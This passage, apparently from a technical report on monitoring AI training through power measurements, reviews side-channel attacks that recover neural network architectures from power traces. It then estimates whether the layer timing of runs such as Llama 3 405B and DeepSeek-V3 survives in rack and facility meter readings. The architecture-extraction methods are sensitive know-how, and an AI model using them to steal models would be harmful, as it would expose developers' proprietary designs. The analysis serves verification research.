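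The power readings also distinguished convolutional from fully connected layers with 97.7% accuracy. This was a fairly easy task, because a convolutional layer took more than a hundred times as long as a fully connected layer with the same number of parameters. The sizes of the layers came from the traffic. Each layer's gradients travel separately, with one value for each weight and one for each bias, a constant that every neuron or filter adds to its result. The number of biases therefore equals the number of filters. For a convolution with square filters, the number of weights is

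W = N_prev · N · k²

where N_prev is the number of filters in the previous layer, N the number in this one, and k the filter width. If the previous layer has 128 filters and this one sends 256 biases and 294,912 weights, then k² is 9 and the filters are 3×3.

Dai and colleagues evaluated the attack on 20 image-recognition networks and report more than 90% accuracy in reconstructing hyperparameters. An observer with only a power meter would not have the traffic data and would have to estimate the sizes another way. The team did not test GPUs, which run layers much faster.

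### A thousand readings a second

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of energy counter at a twentieth of that rate, 1,000 readings a second, and without any network traffic. They still achieved open-set recovery of networks running inference on a CPU. They trained their method on 50,000 traces of 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy by edit distance, or about one correction for every 400 layers. It recovered the hyperparameters with an F1 score of 99.6%, a measure that balances false answers against missed ones.

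At this rate, the boundaries between layers no longer stand out. In one of the traces, a single convolutional layer took up more than half of the readings, while a fully connected layer had only one or two. A recovery method that tries to label as many readings as possible correctly can do well on such a trace by getting the long layers right and neglecting the short ones. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues added a penalty that gives every layer equal weight:

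L = −log(P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ)

Pₘ is the average probability that the method assigns to the correct type over the readings in layer m, and n is the number of layers. If the method misses a layer, that layer's Pₘ is close to zero and the penalty is large, however short the layer is.

When Gao and colleagues applied the method of Maia and colleagues to the same data, it scored 41 percentage points lower on the sequence of layers. The slow readings contained enough information, but the older method was designed for 47,000 readings a second and could not extract it. If one recovery method fails at a low rate, that is therefore only weak evidence that the architecture is safe at that rate.

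Gao and colleagues also recovered the widths of layers (the number of filters in a convolutional layer or outputs in a fully connected one), which Maia and colleagues had not estimated. Widths can take so many values that an attacker cannot record an example of each. Instead, the method estimates a layer's amount of arithmetic from its trace, which grows roughly in proportion to it, and then calculates the width. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters, 64 incoming channels and 32×32 output positions needs 9 × 64 × 1,024 = 589,824 multiplications per filter. If the estimate is 74 million multiplications, the layer has about 125 filters. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the best guess is 128.

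This attack also assumes conventional designs. Gao and colleagues considered only powers of two for the number of filters, four filter sizes and two strides, so the attack would have misidentified a layer with 120 filters. The recovery was open-set in the sense that each test network was new as a whole, though the method already covered its layer types and range of settings.

The result would worry operators more if it had come from a GPU rather than a CPU. If a GPU ran the same network 20 times as fast, each layer would produce a twentieth as many readings, and a layer that had one or two readings on the CPU would usually have none. Getting as many readings per layer as the CPU gave at 1,000 readings a second would require 20,000 a second on the GPU.

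### Choosing from a list at lower rates

The experiments with slower readings are mostly closed-set. In an early one, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured a Raspberry Pi's power draw with an external device (*Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*). *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) reports that Xiang's team could tell six image-recognition networks apart with up to 96.5% accuracy.

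Arefin and Serwadda themselves used a desktop computer with a consumer GPU, an RTX 2060. A free monitoring program read six power sensors on the card 100 times a second while the GPU classified images. They tested attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Networks the attacker had recorded | What the attacker had to name | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten well-known networks | The network | 83% | 10% |
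| 32 variants from seven families | The variant | 64% | 3% |
| One network from each of seven families | The family of a variant | 42% | 14% |

The test in the last row most closely resembles an attack on an unknown architecture. Its accuracy was half that of the first row, even though the attacker only had to name the network's family. Knowing the family doesn't reveal the number of layers, which ranged from 18 to 152 among the ResNet variants in the test, for example. The 83% accuracy was measured with a varied set of images, and it fell to 74% in the same test when the images showed only cats and dogs.

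In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took only seven readings a second, close to the ten a second of a typical rack or facility meter. They ran transformers on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and recorded the power and temperature that the GPU itself reported. Each trace covered 120 seconds of continuous inference, or about 840 readings.

The researchers built nine transformers with 6 to 48 layers in the encoder and decoder, the parts that process the input and produce the output. The models had 8, 12, 16 or 32 attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer that relate the words of a text to one another. A classifier identified the number of heads correctly in every test trace. Given the number of heads, it then identified the number of layers with 96% to 100% accuracy.

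The classifier chose from a short list of architectures, so these figures don't show that it can recover one outside the list. Among the networks with 8 heads, for example, it only had to decide between 6 and 12 layers. The test also included two published translation models from Meta, for which it chose between 12 and 24 layers. The traces for training and testing came from the same networks. The classifier would have given a network with 18 layers one of the listed answers, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test any such case.

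The readings were 143 milliseconds apart, so the classifier probably relied on each network's overall demand on the GPU rather than on individual layers. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that larger transformers drew visibly different amounts of power and heated the GPU at different rates. They let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording so that the traces would be comparable.

They did find a more detailed pattern on a slower laptop GPU, where power climbed in steps as a transformer produced a translation. They attribute the steps to the decoder having to process more text with each new word. But they report that the number of steps increased with the number of layers, which this explanation does not account for. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible pattern from layer to layer.

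Choosing from a list also worked fairly well when the same GPU was doing other work. With large matrix multiplications running alongside, the classifier still identified the family of a published language model 89% of the time on average. The layer-by-layer recovery by Maia and colleagues had failed under a comparable load, which is unsurprising because it needs much more detail.

An observer who knows the GPU, the software and a short list of candidate architectures can therefore sometimes identify the right one even when power is sampled only about as often as a facility meter samples it. In *Energon*, however, the observer measured a single GPU, so differences in average power came from the network. The average power of a whole site also depends on how many accelerators are running and how much power the cooling uses.

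Detecting that training is under way requires even fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 experiment by Rahman and Tajdari that read the GPU's own telemetry once a second. According to Kimpson, the experiment reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Such telemetry can include temperature, clock speed and data transfers as well as power, whereas a rack meter records only power.

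## The durations of iterations, micro-batches and layers in a real training run

Whether a detail of a training run is visible in the total signal from many accelerators depends heavily on how long the detail lasts. Developers rarely publish how long individual layers take, but a run's layout and average speed are enough to estimate this.

Meta's Llama 3 405B (released as Llama 3.1 405B) is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) gives all the necessary numbers. Accelerators have become faster since that 2024 run. All the durations below for this run are estimates, not measurements.

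The main configuration used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, each averaging about 400 trillion operations a second. The network has 126 layers. Each of the 128 replicas had 16 pipeline stages of 8 accelerators (128 × 16 × 8 = 16,384). In each iteration, every replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the whole batch contained about 16.8 million tokens (128 × 16 × 8,192).

### The iteration

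Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs twice as many operations, because it works out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. An iteration therefore lasts

T = 6 · N · B / (G · R)

where N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in the batch, G the number of accelerators and R the operations each performs per second. For Llama 3, the work comes to 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. The accelerators together perform 6.6 × 10¹⁸ a second, so an iteration takes about 6.2 seconds and the cadence is 0.16 Hz. This is a little below the range of 0.2 to 3 Hz in which Choukse and colleagues found most of the power variation of another large job.

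The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which involves no weights. At this sequence length, this comparison adds about 4% to the computation, which would lengthen the iteration to roughly 6.5 seconds.

The time per iteration changed during the run, although the architecture did not. Meta also trained the model on 8,192 accelerators, with the same batch size and a slightly higher speed of 430 trillion operations per second per accelerator. The same formula then gives 11.6 seconds per iteration, or 0.09 Hz. An observer who knew only the iteration time could easily mistake the smaller cluster for a larger network.

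### One layer

Dividing 405 billion parameters by 126 layers gives about 3.2 billion per layer. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and eight accelerators share the work. For one sequence, a layer's forward pass therefore lasts

t = 2 × 3.2 billion × 8,192 / (8 × 400 trillion) ≈ 16 milliseconds

The forward pass would repeat at about 61 Hz if it ran without a break. The backward pass takes twice as long, about 33 milliseconds, and would repeat at 30 Hz.

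These times should add up to the length of the iteration. With 126 layers and 16 pipeline stages, most accelerators work on eight layers, and those in the first and last stages work on seven. Each layer processes 16 sequences, forwards and backwards, so a typical accelerator is busy for 8 × 16 × 49 milliseconds, or about 6.3 seconds. Counting eight layers in every stage makes this slightly more than 6.2 seconds.

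This agreement confirms the layout but not the speed, because both calculations use the same average of 400 trillion operations a second. That average includes time the accelerators spend waiting. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that waiting caused by the pipeline equals 12% of the computing time in this configuration. If an iteration contains 5.5 seconds of computing and 0.7 seconds of waiting, a layer's forward pass takes 14 to 15 milliseconds instead of 16, and its frequency is closer to 70 Hz. The layer frequencies are therefore uncertain by at least 10% to 15%.

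The 12% also reveals the size of a micro-batch. For this kind of pipeline, the ratio of waiting to computing is

(p − 1) / (m · v)

where p is the number of stages, m the number of micro-batches and v the number of separate blocks of layers that each accelerator holds. Chu and colleagues put one layer in each block, so p is 16 and v is 8. The formula gives 12% if m is 16, which means that each micro-batch is a single sequence.

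### The order of the work

Meta assigned the layers to the pipeline stages in turn, so consecutive layers are on different stages. Each micro-batch therefore goes around the pipeline eight times, through one layer at each stage. Its forward pass through the whole network takes about two seconds. But each accelerator switches to a different micro-batch after every layer, so from the outside, micro-batches and layers change at the same rate.

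According to Chu and colleagues, the accelerators complete all their forward passes before they start the backward passes when each replica has fewer than 32 sequences, as here. The natural order is to run one layer on all 16 sequences and then move on to the next layer. This would give the following pattern on a single accelerator:

| Structure | Estimated duration | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 6.2 s | 0.16 Hz |
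| All forward passes | 2.1 s | Once per iteration |
| All backward passes | 4.1 s | Once per iteration |
| One layer, all 16 micro-batches, forward | 0.26 s | 3.8 Hz |
| One layer, all 16 micro-batches, backward | 0.52 s | 1.9 Hz |
| One layer, one micro-batch, forward | 16 ms | 61 Hz |
| One layer, one micro-batch, backward | 33 ms | 30 Hz |
| Average interval between exchanges within a layer, forward | 4 ms | 240 Hz |
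| Single matrix multiplications, forward | 0.1 to 4.5 ms | 220 Hz to over 10 kHz |

A meter that takes ten readings a second would get about 62 readings per iteration, but only one for every six forward passes of a layer. Following a 61 Hz rhythm takes more than 122 readings a second. The ten-reading meter could follow the 1.9 and 3.8 Hz rhythms, but they probably hardly show in its readings, because Llama 3's layers are all the same size and an accelerator does nearly the same work after switching to the next layer.

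Even a clear view of the individual passes would not directly reveal the number of layers. An observer who counted 128 forward pulses on one accelerator would learn the product of layers and micro-batches. This could be 8 layers and 16 micro-batches, or 4 layers and 32 micro-batches. The observer would then need the number of pipeline stages to calculate the network's total number of layers from the number on one accelerator.

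The pattern also depends on the schedule. On 8,192 accelerators, each replica had 32 sequences, enough for Meta to use a schedule that alternates forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. Each accelerator would repeat a cycle of one forward and one backward pass, lasting about 46 milliseconds. Its main rhythm would be near 22 Hz instead of 61 and 30 Hz, even though the network is the same.

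The passes also vary in duration. Meta packs several documents into one training sequence, and a token can attend only to tokens from its own document, so the amount of attention work varies. Chu and colleagues found that, in jobs with sequences of 131,072 tokens, the slowest accelerator spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. The variation should be much smaller at 8,192 tokens, because comparing tokens accounts for only about 4% of the operations. But even small differences affect how well the layers of different replicas line up in time.

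### Why these layers are slower than those in the experiments

A 16-millisecond layer is long by the standards of the single-GPU experiments. ModelSpy's recordings of entire networks lasted 0.12 seconds on average, enough time for an accelerator in the Llama 3 run to complete about seven forward passes of a single layer.

Each layer takes longer in training mainly because it processes 8,192 tokens at once, whereas a model generating text for one user processes one token per pass. Processing a single token is much faster, though not 8,192 times faster, because the chip still has to read all the layer's weights from memory. Engineers prefer large micro-batches in training because the chip then does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. The layers of Llama 3 are also far larger than those of the networks in the experiments, even after each layer is divided among eight accelerators.

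Training is an easier target in one respect, because a sensor on one board could be much slower than the probes in most GPU experiments and still register every layer. At the 1,000 readings a second that DeepTheft used on CPUs, the sensor would take about 16 readings during each forward pass of a layer in the Llama 3 run and 33 during each backward pass.

However, an observer cannot determine both the network's width and the size of its feed-forward part from a layer's duration alone. They would also need to measure the operations inside the layer, which are shorter. The largest matrix multiplications in a Llama 3 layer take about 4.5 milliseconds in the forward pass if they run at the average speed. The smallest, which compute the keys and values for attention, take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

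Tensor parallelism requires exchanges that interrupt these operations. Chu and colleagues count four per layer, two for attention and two for the feed-forward part. Each exchange involves about 270 megabytes of data, so it takes at least half a millisecond at the H100's top connection speed of about 450 gigabytes a second in each direction. These pauses could mark boundaries within a layer, much as the short idle gaps between operations did for Maia and colleagues, but an observer would need thousands of readings a second to see them.

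### A mixture-of-experts run

Llama 3 405B is dense, meaning every token uses every parameter. Many of the large models trained since are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In all but the first three of its 61 layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts and to one more that all tokens share.

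*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a measured iteration time of 19.9 seconds on 2,048 H800 accelerators, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so iterations repeat at 0.05 Hz. Each iteration takes longer than Llama 3's mainly because the run used an eighth as many accelerators and nearly four times as many tokens per batch.

The layer times are again estimates. The accelerators formed 128 pipelines of 16 stages, so each pipeline processed 120 of the batch's 15,360 sequences, and each accelerator did the equivalent of 3.8 layers' work on each of those 120. Subtracting waiting time and the optimizer update leaves 17.6 seconds for about 458 pairs of forward and backward passes through a layer, or 38 milliseconds per pair. The forward pass takes about 13 milliseconds of that.

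A DeepSeek-V3 layer thus takes only slightly less time than a Llama 3 layer, although it does about a tenth of the work per sequence. DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, so one layer's work on one sequence uses the time of one accelerator instead of eight.

Each layer takes much less time on newer hardware. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 256 GB200 accelerators trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 trillion operations a second each. Of the durations in the table below, only the 19.9 seconds was measured.

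| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16,384 H100 | 2,048 H800 | 256 GB200 |
| Iteration | 6.2 s | 19.9 s | About 30 s |
| Tokens per sequence | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| One layer, one sequence, forward | 16 ms | 13 ms | 5 to 6 ms |
| Accelerators that exchange data within a layer | 8 | 64 | 64 |

The last row may matter as much as the durations. In DeepSeek-V3's run, each layer's experts were spread over 64 accelerators, which had to send tokens to one another before the experts could start, and then collect the results. These exchanges kept the accelerators roughly in step from layer to layer. The 128 accelerators at each pipeline stage formed only two of these groups. The 1,024 at each of Llama 3's stages formed 128 groups, and nothing aligned the layers of different groups. Expert routing could therefore make layers more visible in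 a total than in a dense run of the same size.

Routing also makes the layers less regular. The number of tokens an expert receives depends on the data, so some accelerators have more work and the others in their group have to wait. DeepSeek reports that the load stayed well balanced throughout training, but this is not guaranteed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which a router learns to improve its balance score while the actual imbalance grows.

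The work inside a layer is more fragmented too. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplications take up about 70% of the execution time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest is short operations, such as sorting tokens by expert, that are harder to resolve.

### Overlapping communication with computation

Without countermeasures, DeepSeek-V3's accelerators would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation. To avoid this, DeepSeek ran the forward pass of one micro-batch together with the backward pass of another, so that one computed while the other communicated. The two micro-batches' layer boundaries do not coincide. In the measured iteration, this overlapping work took 14.0 of the 19.9 seconds.

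An observer of one accelerator would therefore see two layers at once 70% of the time. The repeating unit would be a forward and a backward pass together, at about 26 Hz, and pauses for communication would largely disappear. A recovery method trained on layers that run one after another would probably do badly on such a trace.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a single program that handles both the communication and the computation of a layer's experts. It divides the experts into small groups, and while one group computes, the next receives its tokens. The reported speed-ups are for inference. In general use, the program ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as separate operations. Keeping the arithmetic circuits, memory and network busy at the same time also pushed the chips to their power limits. This could flatten the power trace within a layer, since a chip held at its limit has little room for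 peaks.

Not every developer gains from overlapping. When Tao and colleagues tried it on four of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, perfect overlap would have raised training speed by up to 17%, but the actual gain was 1%. The simultaneous operations slowed each other down, so matrix multiplications took 20% longer in total and the exchanges between experts took almost twice as long. The team left this kind of overlap out of its training runs. NVIDIA's benchmark on GB200 accelerators also omitted it, because all 64 accelerators of an expert group are on the same fast network and their exchanges are short. On such systems, communication and computation would still alternate within each layer, but an observer would have to detect the alternation within 5 or 6 milliseconds.

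## How the signals of many accelerators add up

The estimated 61 Hz rhythm of forward passes in the Llama 3 run is for a single accelerator, but a facility meter would record the sum of 16,384 such rhythms. The more closely the accelerators' peaks and dips coincide, the more of the rhythm remains in that sum.

### In step and out of step

Any repeating signal is a sum of sine waves, so its total over many accelerators can be worked out one frequency at a time. Suppose that each of N accelerators contributes a wave of amplitude A at frequency f, and that accelerator i runs late by τᵢ seconds. The total is

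P(t) = Σᵢ A cos(2πf(t − τᵢ))

We can represent each wave as an arrow of length A whose direction shows how far the accelerator is through the cycle. If we lay the arrows end to end, the distance from the start of the first to the tip of the last is the amplitude of the total. When all the delays are equal, the N arrows point the same way and the amplitude is N·A, which is called a coherent sum.

If the delays are unrelated, the arrows point in all directions and mostly cancel. The square of the distance they reach is

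A² Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(2πf(τᵢ − τⱼ))

The N terms in which i equals j are each 1, and the others average to zero. The signals therefore add incoherently, with a typical amplitude of √N·A.

For 16,384 accelerators, the two results differ by a factor of 128. If each accelerator's power swings by 10%, the total swings by 10% when the signals add coherently, but by less than 0.1% when they add incoherently.

Measuring many accelerators together can help an observer if they share the signal but not the noise. Across N accelerators, the shared signal grows as N and independent noise only as √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √N. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a single A100, whose power-management circuit produces its own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. They expect these oscillations to add incoherently across cards, so in a large cluster the oscillations should shrink relative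 to the spectral line from training.

Ordinary cloud computing is close to the incoherent case. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs with staggered starts, so its total power changes only over minutes or hours. A large training run is close to the coherent case at its iteration frequency because its GPUs share a gradient exchange. Choukse and colleagues describe the power swing as growing in proportion to the number of GPUs in the job.

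*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) describes the cases in between with a coherence r, the length of the average arrow when each arrow has length 1. It is 1 for perfect synchrony and about 1/√N for unrelated timing. A total with coherence r is r√N times as large as an incoherent one. Because r depends on frequency, the same run can be almost perfectly coherent at the frequency of its iterations and incoherent at the frequency of its layers.

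### The effect of small timing differences

The timing spread s is the standard deviation of the moments at which different replicas reach the same point in an iteration. If these moments follow a bell curve, the fraction of the coherent amplitude that remains is the average of cos(2πfτ) over the curve, which is

g = exp(−2π²f²s²)

Applied to the estimated rhythms of the Llama 3 run, the formula gives these fractions:

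| Timing spread | Iteration, 0.16 Hz | Backward pass of a layer, 30 Hz | Forward pass of a layer, about 60 Hz | Exchanges within a layer, 240 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 5 ms | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 20 ms | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 ms | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The transition is abrupt because both the frequency and the spread are squared. A spread of 0.19 of a cycle, or about 3 milliseconds at 60 Hz, halves the amplitude, and twice that spread leaves only 6%. A spread of 100 milliseconds barely affects the iteration's signal because each iteration lasts so long.

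The summed signal in the recording looks like one replica's power pattern blurred over the range of delays. Features that last much longer than this range keep their shape, and shorter ones merge into an average level.

This result depends on the delays following a bell curve. If 5% of the replicas were hundreds of milliseconds late and the rest were exactly on time, the standard deviation would be large, but about 95% of the amplitude would remain at every frequency. A few very late replicas weaken the pattern much less than small delays in all of them.

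### How far apart replicas run

Whether individual layers remain visible in the combined signal therefore depends on timing differences of a few milliseconds between replicas. Several studies of stragglers, the accelerators or processes that finish later than the others, are relevant, but none reports the timing spread between the replicas of a large run in milliseconds.

The closest measurements come from inside a single server. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, timed about 300,000 exchanges while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight NVIDIA accelerators. Although the accelerators were identical and had equal work, they reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, mostly because matrix multiplications ran slightly faster on some chips than on others. Holding the clock speed constant reduced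 the differences but did not remove them. The slowest accelerator also changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a single faulty chip would not solve the problem.

These differences cannot build up within a server, because its accelerators wait for one another at every exchange. Replicas have no such correction until the end of the iteration. Suppose that they start an iteration together, and that the duration of each layer's forward pass then varies independently by 0.5 milliseconds from replica to replica. After n passes, the timing spread is

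s = 0.5 ms · √n

An accelerator in the Llama 3 run made 128 forward passes per iteration. If each pass added an independent timing variation of 0.5 milliseconds, the spread between accelerators would be 2 milliseconds after 16 passes, and the combined signal would keep 75% of its amplitude at 60 Hz. After all 128 passes, the spread would be 5.7 milliseconds and 10% of the amplitude would remain. The 0.5 milliseconds is an assumption, chosen to be similar in size to the differences that Devraj and colleagues measured within servers.

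Lasting differences in speed push replicas out of step faster than random ones do. A replica that is 0.1% slower than the others is 2 milliseconds behind after the forward passes and 6 milliseconds behind at the end of the iteration. For the combined signal to keep half its amplitude at 60 Hz until the end, the replicas would have to stay within about 3 milliseconds of one another over 6.2 seconds, which is a speed difference of about 0.05%.

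Real jobs often have much larger differences. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs that ran at ByteDance on at least 128 GPUs each, and estimated that 42.5% took at least 10% longer than they would have if equal tasks had taken equal time. One common cause was text of uneven length, since one document of 32,000 tokens requires far more attention computation than 32 documents of 1,000. On average, jobs with this problem took 1.34 times as long as they should have. That would add about two seconds to an iteration that should take six, enough to blur rhythms much slower than those of the layers.

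Another cause was garbage collection, in which Python pauses a process to free unused memory. The pauses lasted hundreds of milliseconds and occurred at different times in different processes. One pause would put a replica more than ten forward passes behind, but the others can still line up if only a few replicas pause in the same iteration.

Heat can also slow individual chips. *Guard* (2026) reports that a rise from 50°C to 77°C can lower a GPU's clock speed from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz. *Lit Silicon* (2025) found that even within one server, hotter GPUs fall behind during language-model training and then delay the cooler ones.

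These studies were designed to find wasted time, so they mostly report relative slowdowns. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025), for example, found stragglers in 65% of the iterations of 350 jobs, but gives the differences between workers as ratios. ByteDance probably already has the data to calculate the timing spread, if its machines' clocks agree to within about a millisecond. Its profiling tool synchronizes the clocks of all the machines in a job and records when each micro-batch starts and ends.

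The ByteDance jobs may also be a poor guide to the best-run training, because waiting costs money and engineers try to reduce the timing differences that cause it. When Lin and colleagues distributed documents more evenly in one job, throughput rose by 23.9%. In another job, with 128 replicas, making all processes collect garbage at the same time raised it by 12.6%. Such changes also align the replicas' layers more closely in time, so the most efficient runs may reveal the most about the network's architecture.

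### Replicas as the independent units

The formula for g is an average over many replicas. A real run has a limited number, and their arrows never cancel exactly. With M replicas, the typical fraction of the coherent amplitude is

√(g² + (1 − g²)/M)

If the replicas' timings are unrelated, g is zero and only 1/√M remains, which is about 9% for the 128 replicas of the Llama 3 run. The accelerators within a replica depend on one another and cannot drift apart freely, so M counts replicas rather than all 16,384 accelerators, which would give 0.8%.

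GPUs synchronize far more often within a tensor-parallel group than between replicas. *MCCL* (2026) lists the exchanges for one pipeline stage of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The stage runs on 1,024 GPUs, divided into 64 tensor-parallel groups of 16, and has about 524,000 gathering operations within these groups and 16 between replicas. If both numbers are totals for the whole stage, each group synchronizes internally about 8,000 times for every time it synchronizes with the other replicas.

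The remaining 9% has the right frequency, so it could show how long a layer takes. But its size and phase depend on the random pattern of delays and change whenever the delays do, so an observer could not infer the shape of a layer from it, as they could from a single accelerator's signal.

Some forms of training keep replicas more closely synchronized. In fully sharded data parallelism, each accelerator saves memory by storing only part of every layer's weights, and it must gather the rest from other accelerators before it can use the layer. Devraj and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B this way on two tensor-parallel groups of four GPUs each. The group without the slowest GPU still waited 92% to 97% as long as the group with it, so a delay in one group spread to the other. If a large run gathers weights anew for every layer, many of its replicas could process each layer at roughly the same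 time. In the ByteDance jobs, each pipeline stage gathered its weights only once per iteration and kept them for all the micro-batches, which lets the replicas drift much further out of sync.

### Why a rack may reveal more than a site

A rack meter may show the neural network's layers when a facility meter does not, because tensor parallelism keeps neighbouring accelerators in step. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 accelerators. A fast internal network joins them in groups of 72, and each group occupies two racks of 36.

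If the accelerators in a group exchange data in every layer, as in tensor or expert parallelism, all 36 in a rack work on the same layer at nearly the same time, so a rack meter would record an almost coherent sum of their signals. The whole site has about 1,150 such groups. If their timings were independent, the layer pattern would be 1/√1,150, or about 3%, as large relative to total power as it is in one rack. This is the extreme case, because groups in the same replica also depend on one another.

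The finest details could fade even within a rack. A timing spread of 1 millisecond between the accelerators leaves 93% of a 60 Hz rhythm but only 32% of a 240 Hz rhythm, so the layers would still be visible but the operations inside them would start to merge. With a spread of 0.2 milliseconds, 96% of the 240 Hz rhythm would remain. Devraj and colleagues measured spreads across this whole range, so their results do not show whether even a fast enough rack meter could pick out single operations.

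An observer with meters on many racks can also shift the separate recordings in time until their patterns match, and then add them. This restores a coherent sum even if the racks ran tens of milliseconds apart. A facility meter adds the signals before anyone can correct the delays. It would therefore reveal less about the architecture than rack meters would, which suits an inspector who wants to know that training is running but not what is being trained.

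A rack's measurements are less informative when its servers belong to different replicas or pipeline stages. With four unrelated groups behind the meter, half of the coherent amplitude would remain.

### Staggered pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism introduces delays on purpose, since each stage has to wait for the previous one. If there are p stages and each runs d seconds behind the one before, the fraction of the amplitude left in their sum is

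|sin(πpfd) / (p · sin(πfd))|

This result depends strongly on d. In the Llama 3 run, a forward pass through one layer took about 16 milliseconds. If handing over the results took no time, stage two would start its first micro-batch exactly when stage one started its second. The delay would be one full cycle, so the passes in all 16 stages would line up.

The handover does take time, however. The results for one micro-batch come to about 270 megabytes. If the eight accelerators of a stage each send an eighth of this over a link of 400 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 0.7 milliseconds. That is a small part of a cycle, but it adds up from stage to stage:

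| Extra delay per stage | Amplitude left in the sum of 16 stages, at about 60 Hz |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.25 ms | 90% |
| 0.5 ms | 64% |
| 0.7 ms | About 40% |
| 1 ms | None |

At 1 millisecond, the last stages are nearly a whole cycle out of step with the first, so the 16 arrows form a closed circle and cancel. A change of a few tenths of a millisecond in the network could make a replica's layer rhythm clearly visible or remove it. If 40% of the ripple survives within each replica, and 9% of that survives when replicas with unrelated timing are added together, the site's ripple relative to its total power is about 4% of a single accelerator's.

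The slower 3.8 Hz rhythm, at which an accelerator moves on to its next layer, is weakened more. The 16 stages switch layers one after another, about 16 milliseconds apart, so the switches are spread evenly over the 0.26-second cycle and their signals cancel almost completely.

The stages also work on different layers at any given moment, which hardly matters if the layers are all alike. But in a network with several kinds of layer, a feature of one layer appears in only a sixteenth of the accelerators at a time, mixed with the signals from the other layers. To recover the order of the layers, as ModelSpy does from a single GPU, an observer would first have to separate these signals.

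Layer durations are hard to read from a pipeline as well, because the other stages have to wait for the slowest one. Lin and colleagues tested a job with four stages of nine transformer layers each. The last stage also scored every possible next token, which took more than nine times as long as a transformer layer, so its forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's. An observer who divided the interval between micro-batches by nine would greatly overestimate the time a layer takes.

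### Other jobs behind the same meter

Most sites run several jobs at once, which dilutes the signal of each one. A job that uses a share w of the site's power can contribute only w times its relative swing to the total. Other jobs that run in iterations also add their own lines to the spectrum.

Kimpson and colleagues model a site in which one large training run accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work. Four smaller training runs share 5%, or 1.25% each, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. If every run's power swings by the same percentage, the line at the large run's cadence is 72 times as strong as the line from a small training run, and an observer would have little trouble telling the two apart.

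The comparison is less favourable for layers. A small run may consist of a single replica, so there are no other replicas for its layers to fall out of step with. If the large run keeps only 9% of its layer amplitude, its layer rhythm is about six times as strong as the small run's, instead of 72 times. Several small jobs could produce layer lines of similar strength, and the observer would have to work out which line belongs to which job.

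Jobs whose power rises and falls at nearly the same rate can also cancel or reinforce one another. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) explains that a half-second delay turns the peaks of a 1 Hz cycle into dips. When several jobs started almost in step, their total power varied with a standard deviation of 0.93 megawatts. Random starting times reduced this to 0.55 megawatts, and coordinated ones to 0.49. A delay that cancels one frequency does not cancel all of them, though. Half a second is one full cycle at 2 Hz, so components at that frequency stay in step.

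Le Roux Tardif questions whether separate jobs stay independent. If a site limits its total power, it slows down the accelerators whenever the total is too high, so each job's progress depends on how much power the others draw. In his calculations and simulations, a fast limiter pushes the jobs' peaks apart, but one that reacts more than half an iteration late can synchronize them. An observer would then see one strong line and could mistake several runs for one large run. He had no data from a real site, so this is still conjecture.

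### Averaging over many iterations

Because every iteration repeats the same operations, an observer can reduce noise by cutting the recording into iterations, lining them up and averaging them. Each iteration takes 6.2 seconds, so a day's recording contains about 14,000 of them. A pattern that occurs at the same place in every iteration keeps its full amplitude in the average, while noise that is unrelated from one iteration to the next shrinks by a factor of √14,000. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio up to 118-fold.

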